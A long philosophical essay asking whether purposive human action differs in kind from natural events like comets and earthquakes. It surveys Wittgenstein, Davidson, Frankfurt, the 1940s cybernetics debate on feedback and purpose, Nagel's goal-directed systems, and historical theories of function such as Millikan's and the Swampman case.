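# Human action and natural causes: does purposive behaviour differ in kind from comets and earthquakes?

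## What separates a person's action from a comet's flight or an earthquake?

The philosophy of action studies what people do, how it differs from what merely happens, and what sort of explanation each calls for. Suppose a woman at her kitchen table reaches for a glass of water. If someone asks her why, she answers that she wants a drink. If an earthquake shakes the same glass off the table, that has an explanation too. Two blocks of rock had locked together along a fault, strain built up until they slipped, and the waves from the slip reached the kitchen. Only the explanation of the woman's movement involves a purpose.

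Philosophers call an explanation like the woman's purposive, or teleological, from the Greek word for an end. It cites a result that has not happened yet and may never happen, since she reached in order to drink even if she then drops the glass. The explanation of the glass's fall, by contrast, cites an earlier event that caused it. Yet the woman is also a physical thing. Her nerves fired, her muscles contracted, and her arm moved according to the laws of mechanics. So it is unclear whether "in order to drink" adds anything to the physical explanation or only restates part of it.

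### Acting and acting on purpose

The philosopher John Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, thinks an earthquake can act, as a person can. He defines acting as bringing about a change, and the wind does that when it bends a branch. "Bend" means the same whether the subject is the wind or a blacksmith. If it implied intention only for the blacksmith, it would be ambiguous, and it isn't. Likewise, an earthquake can shake a glass off a table in the same sense that a clumsy guest can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agency in a very broad sense is "virtually everywhere", though philosophers usually use the word much more narrowly, for the performance of intentional actions.

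Being active is also different from being voluntary. A man who treads on an ant as he crosses the garden kills it, but not voluntarily, because he does not know he is doing it. A child may voluntarily let an adult pick it up and carry it, although the child is doing nothing. Both examples are Hyman's, and they seem right. If they are, the woman and earthquakes both make things happen, and what sets her apart must be that she does so on purpose.

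### Wittgenstein's subtraction

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the problem its best-known form in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asked "what is left over" if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a common but contested reading of this question. On that reading, some risings of arms are actions and others are not, as when someone tickles a sleeper and the arm jerks, and what is left over is whatever the actions have and the jerks lack. In most modern answers, this is something mental. Donald Davidson, for instance, held that an action is a bodily movement that the agent's desire and belief cause and explain.

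Wittgenstein himself does not seem to have expected a remainder of that sort. A few remarks earlier, he denies that a wish is an instrument for getting one's arm to move. A few remarks later, he imagines someone who decides to pull a bell at five o'clock, and he compares two reports of what happens when the clock strikes: "my arm makes this movement" and "I raise my arm". Someone who gave the first report might want to add that he sees his arm going up, as if he had been waiting to find out, but people don't talk about their own actions that way. Wittgenstein suggests that voluntary movement is marked by "the absence of surprise".

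Hyman finds this needlessly mysterious. He says that what is left over is that I made it happen. That is true, but it does not help much to distinguish the person from the earthquake in the kitchen example. If we subtract the glass's fall from the earthquake's shaking it off the table, we are likewise left with the fact that the earthquake made it happen. Hyman would accept this, since he does not think that action as such distinguishes people from the rest of nature.

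Other philosophers reject what they call "additive" or "decompositional" accounts, which treat raising an arm as the arm's rising plus some further item, with each part describable without mentioning action. Red things differ from other coloured things, but no second property, added to being coloured, makes a thing red. Perhaps actions likewise differ from other movements without being movements plus some further item.

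Douglas Lavin argues that the stages of an action cannot be mere happenings. Suppose the woman's reach is a basic action, one she does not do by doing anything else. It still takes time, so it has stages, such as her elbow straightening and her fingers opening. If these are mere happenings, then her reach is also just something that goes on in her. Lavin thinks an agent in this position would be estranged from what she does and could not know it as agents ordinarily do. Michael Thompson reaches a similar conclusion by dividing actions into parts. Someone who pushes a stone from one spot to another on purpose also pushes it half the way on purpose, and a quarter of the way, and so on, so no part of the action, however small, is only movement.

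These arguments do not seem decisive. A person can purposely push a stone the whole way without having any purpose that concerns the first hundredth of it, in which case cutting the action into parts does reach mere movement. Nor is it obvious that the woman is alienated from her reach because she has no separate aim in straightening her elbow. But the critics are right that the subtraction assumes that the very same movement found inside an action could have occurred without one. Giving up the subtraction also raises a difficulty, since a physiologist can describe the arm's rising without mentioning any aim, and anyone who denies that this rising is a component of the action must explain how the two are related.

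### One event, several descriptions

An example from Davidson helps explain what it means to do something on purpose. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, the man has done one thing, which can be described in these three ways. It was intentional under the first two descriptions but not the third. Alerting the burglar is still something he did, because the event was intentional under at least one description.

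The woman may also wake the cat as she reaches for the glass. She meant only to reach for the glass, but she still woke the cat. The earthquake woke the cat too, broke the glass and cracked the kitchen wall, but there is no description under which it did any of this on purpose. This seems a better way to state the contrast than saying that the woman acts and the earthquake merely occurs.

Philosophers disagree about how to count actions. Alvin Goldman holds that flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are different actions, because they involve different properties, and that the flipping "generates" the alerting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an awkward result of this view, that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling is engaged in three pumpings. Davidson's way of counting also has an awkward result. If a man poisons a household by moving his hands on a pump, and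 that movement is the poisoning, then by causing the poisoning the movement appears to have caused itself. This dispute matters little here, because both sides hold that what a person does unintentionally depends on what the person does intentionally.

Sensitivity to description is a more important difference. Whether a person did something intentionally depends partly on how they conceived of what they were doing. Suppose a man wanted to turn on the light, and turning it on was in fact the same act as alerting a burglar. It does not follow that he wanted to alert the burglar. The sun, by contrast, pulls a comet the same way however anyone describes or conceives of either.

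### From comet to person

A contrast that looks sharp between people and comets may look less sharp when we consider the cases in between.

A comet's position and speed at a given moment, together with the sun's pull, determine nearly all of its path. If a passing planet deflects the comet, nothing in it acts to restore the old course. An earthquake, unlike a comet's flight, releases stored energy. A small slip can release strain that took centuries to build up, so the effect is far out of proportion to the trigger. A fault resembles a muscle in this one respect, but it does not adjust itself to reach any result.

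If a ship turns, a homing torpedo aimed at it turns too, because a mechanism feeds the torpedo's errors back into its steering. This is goal-directed behaviour, which means behaviour that tends towards some result and changes so as to reach it, with or without a mind. But the torpedo's target came from the people who built and fired it, and the torpedo is no better or worse off if it hits. A bacterium swimming towards food has no builder, and it dies if it fails to feed. So the goal seems to be the bacterium's own in a way that hitting the ship is not the torpedo's.

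In 1978, Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking on its own with one whose legs a boy is moving by strings tied to them. The legs might trace the same paths, but the first spider is moving its legs, while the movement of the second spider's legs is something that happens to it. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to make the point that an animal's movements can have a purpose *for the animal*. Frankfurt thought that a person's raising an arm and the arm's merely rising differ in the same way as the two spiders' movements do, and he concluded that no explanation of this difference can rely on higher faculties that spiders lack.

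The lecture slides *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* question whether spiders lack intentions, using the example of *Portia*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders and takes detours to reach them. The slides also quote Denis Buehler's view that spiders very likely have no intentions made up of concepts, but that many animals without such intentions still control their behaviour flexibly. If Buehler is right, *Portia* is not a counterexample to Frankfurt's argument.

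Unlike any spider, the woman can say why she is reaching. She can also weigh reasons against each other and carry out a plan that takes months. Davidson thought this difference decisive. An intentional action is done for a reason, acting for a reason requires beliefs, and in his view only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs. He concluded that animals do not act intentionally. Since he also held that every action is intentional under some description, he seems committed to saying that animals do not act at all. Helen Steward replies that this demands too much of agents, citing research that suggests children recognise agents before they attribute beliefs to anyone. Evidence about how children acquire a concept may not settle what the concept requires. Still, it is hard to believe that a cat stalking a bird is not doing anything, and a theory with that consequence needs very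 good independent arguments.

### Three ways to differ in kind

The claim that a person's action differs in kind from a comet's flight or an earthquake can mean at least three things. It can mean that the person has some power or component, such as a soul or a will, that rocks lack. It can mean that the action has different causes, either because desires and intentions are among them or because the causing itself is of a special sort. Or it can mean that explaining the action requires giving its purpose as well as its origin.

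A philosopher can hold that actions differ from mere happenings in their causes but not in their ingredients. Frankfurt complained that on causal theories the two do not differ "essentially in themselves at all", a passage reproduced in the slides *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*. He described these theories correctly. For a causal theorist, an action is rather like a sunburn, which may look and feel the same as another burn but differs in being caused by the sun. Frankfurt objected that a person would then have to learn that she was acting by understanding what had caused her movement, and not by being aware of what was going on at the time.

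Davidson adds a difference in how actions are explained. He thought reasons are causes in the same sense as the tremor is. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he also held that no strict deterministic laws connect mental states with physical states, or with one another, so physical theory cannot capture the mental. George Wilson and Scott Sehon go further and deny that explanations by purpose are causal at all. This does not commit them to any extra ingredient in the woman. Roderick Chisholm holds that a person, and not merely an event in the person, can be a cause, while others appeal to acts of will that have no cause. Erasmus Mayr agrees with Chisholm that causation by agents is irreducible, but tries to show that it is not essentially different from what other substances in nature do.

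Causation, causal laws and determinism are easy to confuse in these disputes. A causal law is a general statement that events of one kind cause events of another. We can know that the earthquake broke the glass without being able to state such a law. Determinism is the much stronger claim that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If the earthquake had made the glass very likely, but not certain, to fall, it could still have caused the fall. So the woman's reach could have had causes without being inevitable.

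Reduction also differs from elimination. To reduce something is to say what it consists in, using only terms that do not presuppose it, as when physicists say that the temperature of a gas consists in the average energy of its molecules' motion. To eliminate something is to deny that it exists, as chemists did with phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Someone who reduces purposes agrees that the woman reached in order to drink and then says what that consists in, while someone who eliminates them denies that, strictly speaking, she reached for any purpose. A philosopher can refuse to do either without believing in souls. Hyman defines action in terms of causing and change, but his definition is not a reduction, since he does not think those ideas are any simpler than the idea of action. He calls it "connective", a word he borrows from P. F. Strawson, because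 it shows how several equally basic ideas are related.

### How ends left physics

Aristotle would not have thought that human action posed a special problem here. He distinguished four kinds of cause, or four ways of answering why a thing is as it is. A house has a material cause in its bricks and timber, a formal cause in their arrangement, an efficient cause in the builder or the builder's craft, and a final cause in the shelter it is for. He thought natural things could have final causes too. Front teeth grow sharp for the sake of biting, and spiders make webs for the sake of something although they neither inquire nor deliberate. But he did not think everything had a final cause. He wrote that an eclipse perhaps has none, and he attributed earthquakes to wind trapped in the earth. He therefore distinguished human action from earthquakes, but grouped it with the spider's web-making and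 the growth of teeth.

That line moved in the seventeenth century. Francis Bacon wrote that the search for final causes corrupts the sciences, except those that deal with human action, and René Descartes refused to use them in physics. Several philosophers of the period also came to regard matter as inert, able to pass motion on but not to originate it. Descartes, Thomas Hobbes and later David Hume held that a movement is an action if it is the effect of a desire, a volition or an act of will. John Locke argued that when one ball strikes another it only passes on motion it had received, and that we get our idea of really producing motion from moving our own limbs by a thought. Hyman replies that Locke denies the ball this power only because it loses as much motion as the other gains. A real producer would have to add to the total, which would be a miracle, and people do not perform miracles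 when they lift their arms. Followed through, Locke's argument eliminates action from nature altogether, including the woman's. The idea that action requires a will nevertheless lasted into the nineteenth century, when John Stuart Mill defined an action as a volition followed by an effect. By that definition, nothing without a will can act, however accurately it steers towards a target.

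## Is purpose just behaviour corrected by feedback?

During the Second World War, engineers built machines that steered towards targets but had no will. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns, which had to forecast where a plane would be when the shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one. The two men and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth developed this idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), arguing that a machine can have a purpose in the same sense as an animal or a person.

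If purpose were just behaviour corrected by feedback, an engineer could explain how the woman reaching for her glass differs from a comet. "She reached in order to drink" would be true because of how her movements were controlled, without requiring a soul or a special kind of cause.

### From behaviour to purpose

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in a thing's relation to its surroundings that is detectable from outside. They ignore what is inside the thing so that they can classify machines and organisms by the same standard.

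They first separate active from passive behaviour. A thing is active if it supplies the energy for what it does, even if it got that energy from elsewhere earlier. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which uses energy that stays in the air around it. By this test a comet seems passive, but an earthquake is active because it releases stored energy.

Active behaviour is then either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. The essay concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argues that we can't do without the notion of purpose, since we know it from our own voluntary actions. In its example, someone who decides to bring a glass of water to her mouth selects the purpose, and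 the movements follow automatically, without her commanding certain muscles to contract in a certain order. According to the essay, this is why physiologists had learned so little about voluntary action by stimulating the motor areas of the brain, since an electrode sets off the pathways that lead to the muscles without setting off a purpose.

They reject the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose and moves in an orderly way, but it does not work towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it works whether or not it hits anything, and its owner can fire it at random. A roulette wheel is designed to favour no result. In a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, the target affects the steering, so they call the torpedo's purpose intrinsic, meaning only that the goal plays a part in how it works.

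The torpedo relies on negative feedback. In engineering, feedback means that some of a machine's output returns to it as input. If the returning signal adds to the original one, as in some amplifiers, the feedback is positive. In negative feedback, the thing's distance from its goal controls what it does next and holds back movements that would carry it too far. The essay states that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, but it also classes some purposeful behaviour as free of feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. These claims are consistent only if seeing the frog before the strike is enough to meet the requirement. The essay reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour corrected along the way by signals from the goal.

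Their last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone. They suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in their ability to make high-order predictions. This view places people, cats and torpedoes on a single scale.

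Explaining purpose as feedback doesn't require a cause that comes after its effect. The torpedo steers in response to its present error, not to the explosion that may follow. Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought scientists were right to give up backward causation but wrong to discard purpose with it.

### Correcting too little and too much

Suppose a machine starts 10 metres to the right of its target and, at each step, corrects a fraction *k* of its error. Each step multiplies the error by (1 − *k*), so after *n* steps it is 10 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ metres. A negative error means the machine has crossed to the left of the target.

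| *k* | Errors after 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.25, … |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −5, 2.5, −1.25, … |
| 2 | −10, 10, −10, … |
| 2.5 | −15, 22.5, −33.75, … |

The errors shrink when *k* is between 0 and 2. Above 2, the machine still turns towards the target every time, but it goes so far past it that each error is larger than the last.

Delay can do similar damage, because a machine acting on old information may be correcting an error that no longer exists. In the driving experiments behind *Traffic Dynamics*, drivers following another car sped up or slowed down in proportion to the difference between the two cars' speeds about 1.5 seconds earlier, with a constant of proportionality of about 0.37 per second. In theory, a long line of cars becomes unstable when the delay multiplied by this constant exceeds one half, and here the product is about 0.56. A small change of speed at the front can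 therefore grow as it passes down the line, even though every driver is trying to match the speed of the car ahead.

A comet, by contrast, does not correct its course. After Jupiter deflects it, the force on it depends on where it is, not on how far it is from its old orbit.

Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that people with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, move like a machine that corrects too much. At rest, these patients show no obvious problem. But when they try to carry a glass of water from a table to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The researchers proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

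The resemblance is some evidence that feedback guides human reaching, but much weaker evidence that having a purpose consists in being guided by feedback. The patient has the same purpose as the woman in her kitchen, and only the correction has gone wrong. Someone who saw only the widening swings might not guess that the patient wanted a drink.

### The exchange of 1950

The philosopher Ducasse had already discussed a self-correcting machine in 1926, in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. His example was a water tank with a ball float. When someone draws off water, the ball drops and opens the intake pipe, so the fall in the water level causes its own reversal. He saw no purpose in this, since "automatism is one thing and purposiveness another". He thought that if we call the restored level an end and not merely an effect, we do so because we want the tank to be full.

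For Ducasse, an act is purposive only if the agent believes it will have some result, desires that result, and acts because of the belief and desire together. A prospector digs for gold believing that he may find some, whereas a squirrel storing nuts presumably has no belief about next winter, so it is not storing them in order to avoid starving. This account is compatible with mechanism, because Ducasse allowed that beliefs and desires might be nerve currents, as long as the agent has them.

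Richard Taylor, who later argued that persons themselves cause their actions, began his attack on the cyberneticists in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) with their definitions. If behaviour is any change in a thing's relation to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever other things move around it. He also noted that they never defined "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. If that is all it means, a block of rock that has slipped along a fault seems to have had a goal, because its slipping was active and it ended up in a definite spatial relation to the block beside it.

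Negative feedback was supposed to be more exact, but the 1943 essay defines it as control by a thing's distance from a goal, which makes it circular to reduce purpose to feedback. Taylor avoided the circularity by dropping the word "goal" and saying that the effects of an object's behaviour indirectly act back on it and oppose whatever it is doing. This definition may cover too much. When a gust of wind disturbs a pendulum, gravity pulls it back towards its lowest point, and a physicist can describe this as a loop in which the bob's position affects the force and the force affects the position. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that both sides in the dispute had accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds, but the pendulum suggests that they were wrong to do so.

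Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. They imagined a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They thought we should analyse the car's behaviour in much the same way whether a human driver or mechanical sensors and controls steer it. In either case, if the man dodges, the car turns after him. According to Tugby's *Teleology*, they also denied that a machine's purpose is really its designer's, since a weapon might keep hunting targets that its designer never intended. They conceded that purposefulness comes in degrees, and seemed content to find some of it in a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel.

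Taylor answered that people often pursue things that don't exist or never come about, and they can't receive signals from such things. He also doubted that an observer could identify the goal of anything inanimate without tacitly relying on human purposes. Until the last moment, the car's path may fit an attempt to frighten the man just as well as an attempt to hit him. A driver doesn't have to watch the car to know which she is trying to do. Following Ducasse, Taylor proposed that purposive behaviour involves desire and belief, though he used "belief" very broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, then on Taylor's usage he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

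Taylor added that the cyberneticists' thesis was at least thirty years old, since Ralph Barton Perry had examined almost the same one, including the examples of thermostats and steam governors. Perry's own provisional definition, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, was that an action is purposive if its agreement with what the agent expects determines it.

Taylor seems to be right that the car's movements do not determine its purpose, but it doesn't follow that the mechanical car has none. If beliefs and desires could be mechanisms, as Ducasse allowed, we need to know whether the car's sensors and controls amount to beliefs and desires, and we can't decide that by pointing out that they are mechanical.

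### Missing goals and rival goals

In 1959, Israel Scheffler raised two related difficulties for the feedback account. The first is that the goal may be absent. A cat may crouch at a hole, waiting for a mouse that has already left. No mouse is there to send it signals, so feedback from a mouse cannot be correcting its behaviour. The second is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A dog shut in a cave and pawing at the door may be trying to get out, to reach food on the other side, or to bring its owner. If the door stays shut, the dog achieves none of these, and its pawing is no better evidence of one goal than of the others.

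Tugby gives the example of his baby son crying at night while both parents sleep through it. The baby might want milk, play or a cuddle. If a goal is just the state that a pattern of behaviour leads to, then on a night when nobody comes there is no fact about what the crying was for, rather than just a fact the parents can't know.

Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed a more careful account, based on how a system behaves across a range of circumstances. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if it adjusts to keep heading for the goal when something would otherwise throw it off course.

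Nagel put this more formally. Suppose that whether a system is in its goal state, *G*, depends on the states of its parts. Nagel calls a change in one part that would by itself take the system out of *G* a "primary variation". The system is directed towards *G* if, for some range of primary variations, its parts compensate so that it stays in *G* or returns to it. The wider the range, the more strongly directed the system is. One of his examples is mammals' blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles adjust how fast they release water into it.

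This helps with Scheffler's difficulties, because the goal now depends on what the system would do and not only on what it does. The cat would pounce if a mouse appeared. We can find out whether the dog is seeking food or freedom by putting food inside the cave and seeing whether the dog keeps pawing.

### The marble and the fault

A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent. It reaches the bottom from any side, and if someone pushes it away, it rolls back. Nagel did not want to say that the marble has a goal, so he required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent of one another. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, weighted arms spread as the engine speeds up, and their spread reduces the flow of steam. If we unhitch the governor, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. In the bowl, by contrast, the laws of mechanics fix the force on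 the marble given how far it has moved.

Rock under strain is a harder test. It can reach low strain through one large slip or many small ones, and from many starting points, so it has some plasticity. It looks less persistent because it may not slip for centuries while strain builds up, but a thermostat also does nothing until the temperature crosses a threshold. Independence does not clearly exclude the rock either, since the speed at which the two sides are forced past each other does not determine the friction between them. An earthquake would then count as a crude way of pursuing low strain, which is hard to believe.

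Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that no condition of this sort can succeed. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum has a goal when it hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, we can give the pendulum a steel bob and put a magnet under it. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other. Nagel's final version requires the system's own structure to bring about the balance between disturbing and restoring forces, so that taking the system apart destroys the balance. But smashing a bowl also destroys the balance of forces on a ball inside it.

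Complexity does not give a system a goal either. Bedau imagines a pendulum with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. He thinks this pendulum has no more of a goal than an ordinary one.

I think Bedau's pendulum has no goal, but a defender of feedback can explain why. The traffic changes the pendulum whether or not the bob is out of place, so nothing in the apparatus detects the bob's error and uses it to control anything. In the marble and the fault, the displacement supplies the energy for the return, whereas in a thermostat a small bend in a metal strip switches a furnace that has its own fuel. Perhaps a goal-directed system must have a part that detects the error and thereby controls a separate source of energy. That would exclude marbles, pendulums and earthquakes but include torpedoes,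 kidneys and reaching arms. If we gave Bedau's pendulum a sensor that strengthened the magnet whenever the bob strayed, it would no longer be obvious that the pendulum had no goal. Ducasse's tank would also count as goal-directed, which seems acceptable as long as we don't infer that the tank has desires.

Another defence is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only slightly. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, warn against treating such matters as either-or. A notion that applied to nearly every process could still distinguish some from others, contrary to Nagel's worry, just as we can tell hot things from cold ones although everything has a temperature. But if goals are everywhere, having one can't be what sets the woman apart from the earthquake, and the defender would have to rely entirely on how goal-directed she is.

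### Does a goal have to benefit something?

According to Bedau, a marble in a bowl lacks a goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything. If an animal kept its balance using an organ like a marble in a bowl, the marble would move exactly as before, but it would now belong to a goal-directed system. The same is true if people use the marble and bowl to measure how stable a surface is. Being part of something larger and more complicated isn't enough to make the marble part of a goal-directed system. A solar system with many planets, moons and comets could contain a simple system that returns to equilibrium, and neither need have a goal.

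Bedau calls something "good for" a thing when it promotes interests that the thing has of its own, whatever anyone else thinks of the thing. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in an emptying bath, although the whirlpool would vanish without water.

Bedau's examples may show less than he wants. A coat peg is useful to people, and as Tugby points out, it has a function without being complex enough to pursue a goal. Bedau's marble seems similar, since it contributes to the goals of an animal or person who already had them. Goals that do no good are also a problem for his proposal. If the water is poisoned, the woman still reaches in order to drink, although drinking will harm her. Bedau could reply that drinking is usually good for people, or that it seems good to her. The first reply makes the purpose of this reach depend on other occasions, and the second appeals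 to her mind. He admits that his proposal needs clarification and qualification.

Still, he has identified something that the feedback account leaves out. If a faulty thermostat holds a room at 35 degrees, it does so plastically and persistently, so by Nagel's test 35 degrees is its goal. That test doesn't explain why we call the thermostat faulty. Bedau can say that the heat benefits nobody. Other philosophers would look to the designer's plan or, for a living thing, to what natural selection favoured.

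### When the goal is never reached

Tugby thinks the cases of failure defeat the whole attempt to reduce goals to behaviour. A homing missile may chase a decoy, though its goal was surely to destroy the aircraft. One reply is that the missile would have hit the aircraft if there had been no decoy, but such conditionals don't always match the goal. The dog in the cave may be trying to get out even though, if someone opened the door, it would feel freezing air on its nose and decide to stay. We could say that it would leave if its goal did not change, but then we are using goals to explain what a goal is. Tugby suspects that saying "under ideal conditions" is circular too, because we have to know the dog's goal to know which conditions are ideal for it.

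He also asks what makes these conditionals true. If the dog would leave because it wants to, then the goal explains the conditional, and the reduction has the explanation backwards.

Others have proposed that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. A thermostat's dial, for example, can represent 20 degrees even if the room never gets that warm. Tugby objects that only something like a mind can represent what does not exist, and that the idea of representation may itself involve purpose.

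A defender has a fairly good answer for thermostats. The shape of the metal strip, the setting of the dial and the wiring make it true that the furnace would come on if the room cooled, and we can describe all of these without mentioning goals. The dog's brain is much more complicated, and cold air can change what it is set to do, but that alone doesn't show that a different sort of fact is involved. Tugby himself does not rule out this kind of solution.

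The missile is a harder case. If its circuits respond to heat and it follows a decoy flare, the circuits have worked as they should. It made a mistake only by the standard of the people who built it. But if the woman picks up vinegar, thinking it is water, she has made a mistake by her own standard, whatever anyone else intended for her. So even if feedback explains how she steers her hand, it does not seem to explain where that standard comes from.

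Tugby concludes that goals rest on irreducible powers. Just as salt is soluble even if it never gets wet, a missile in its bay has a power directed towards destroying a target, and would still have it if it always missed. But he also holds that every power, even an electron's, is directed at some end. A marble's roundness is directed towards rolling, although the marble has no goal. On his view, a system has goals only if its powers are plastic and persistent enough, and he is inclined to set that threshold low. The comet's mass would then be directed towards ends too, and the woman would differ from the comet mainly in how flexible her powers are. Making purpose irreducible, at least in this way, does not restore a sharp line between them.

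Tugby's theory also has trouble with goals that nobody could reach. A mathematician may spend years trying to prove a conjecture that is false. She plainly has a goal, but it is hard to see how anyone could have the power to prove a falsehood. Tugby does not settle the case, but allows that it may involve a form of goal-directedness that does not depend on such powers.

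## Can evolution or self-maintenance give a living thing purposes of its own?

A missile that chases a decoy flare is mistaken by a standard its builder set. The woman who picks up vinegar and a bacterium that swims the wrong way are also mistaken, but they have no builder. Some philosophers look for the standard in how natural selection shaped an organism's ancestors, and others in how the organism's own activity keeps it alive now. If either group is right, a living thing can have purposes that no mind gave it.

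### There because of what it does

Tugby once saw a picture of a donkey curling its top lip as if laughing, and assumed the pose was an accident. He later learned that the movement exposes an organ that senses pheromones. The movement also amuses people, but that is not why donkeys have it.

In 1973, Larry Wright turned this sort of contrast into a short definition of function. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, suggests that earlier philosophers missed this simple account because they expected too much of explanations. Carl Hempel, for example, thought that an explanation must let us infer the thing it explains, and we can't infer that an animal has a heart from its need to pump blood. Wright required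 only that an explanation rule out some alternatives.

He gave a similar formula for goal-directed behaviour, which Koons (1998) also finds in the work of Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who argued with Wiener). An animal does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. The formula allows for failure, since B only has to tend to bring about G. It also seems to exclude earthquakes. A slip along a fault tends to lower the strain in the rock, but it happens because the strain has overcome the friction, not because slips have that tendency.

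Other cases are more awkward for Wright's formula. Godfrey-Smith adapts one from Christopher Boorse, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one. If it didn't, the water would wash it away, so the small rock is there because it holds up the larger rock. Or suppose a stick drifts against a rock, and the water flowing round the stick forms an eddy that pins it in place. The stick stays there because it makes the eddy, so by Wright's formula, making the eddy is its function. That is hard to believe, because nothing would have malfunctioned if the eddy died away and the stick floated off.

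Wright might reply that the eddy explains why the stick stays but not how it got there. But the same is true of the first heart. It presumably arose by a chance mutation, and its pumping only later helped to explain why there were hearts.

### Copies and ancestors

Unlike the stick, a heart has a line of ancestors. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* and an earlier book of hers restrict basic functions to things that belong to such a line. Very roughly, a heart's function is whatever past hearts did that explains, through natural selection, why there are hearts now. Buller quotes her requirement that selection must have favoured the trait "as over against other traits". He prefers a weaker condition, that the trait helped ancestors to survive and reproduce, since it could do that for many generations without a rival.

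Millikan can therefore answer the problem of failure that the feedback account faced. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts pumped. A sperm's tail is for reaching an egg, even though few sperm reach one.

Millikan also has an account of new purposes. A chameleon has a mechanism whose function is to match its skin to its surroundings. If it sits on a carpet that no chameleon has sat on before, its new skin pattern inherits the function of matching that carpet. Millikan calls this a derived function. She points out that a thing may have such a function but be unable to perform it, because the mechanism that made it was working in bad conditions. The woman's intention to pick up this particular glass has no ancestors, but it can derive a function from the mechanisms in her brain that produce intentions, which do have ancestors.

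The historical account also separates function from luck. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples, heat makes fruit flies develop faster and end up smaller. Large flies survive dry air better. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid and the cool ones dry, so the flies grow large where large size helps. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the same chemistry makes the flies small where large size would help. Godfrey-Smith denies that the chemistry of the Middle Eastern flies is for adjusting their size to the humidity, because they would have had it anyway, though an observer who saw only those flies might think it was. His view seems right, and it implies that we should not read a purpose into every useful adjustment.

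A more basic doubt concerns words like "ought". Some lineages died out and others didn't, but it isn't obvious that the survivors met a standard by surviving. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, notes that the moon's gravity helps to explain the tides and its magnetic field doesn't, yet nobody concludes that the gravity is *for* making tides. He quotes William James, who thought that survival becomes a standard only when some onlooker treats it as one. Bauer believes that nature contains real standards, but he thinks that defenders of selection have more to explain. When people have a standard, it affects what they do, as when the woman tastes vinegar and puts the glass down. A standard that consists in facts about dead ancestors doesn't seem to regulate anything.

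Millikan could say that a heart is "supposed to" pump only in the sense that pumping explains why hearts exist. That is enough to distinguish a healthy heart from a diseased one, but it is less clear that it accounts for the woman's mistake, which she can recognise and correct.

### A man with no history

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, and seems to write philosophy.

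Swampman's heart pumps, but it isn't descended from earlier hearts. If functions depend on history, pumping is not its function, and it would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. If he reached for a glass of water on his first evening, neither selection nor learning would explain the movement, so on this view he would not be reaching in order to drink. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts, because he never acquired his words or ideas through contact with the things they are about. Millikan also accepted that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions.

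A theory can avoid this result by basing a trait's function on its prospects instead of its history. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed that the function is the effect that now disposes the trait to succeed under natural selection, so Swampman's heart would have a function at once. Mitchell, in *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, defends the historical theory against the objection from "structural doubles", and argues that Bigelow and Pargetter have given up the task that led people to historical theories, which was to explain why a trait is present. A heart's future usefulness can't explain why it is there now.

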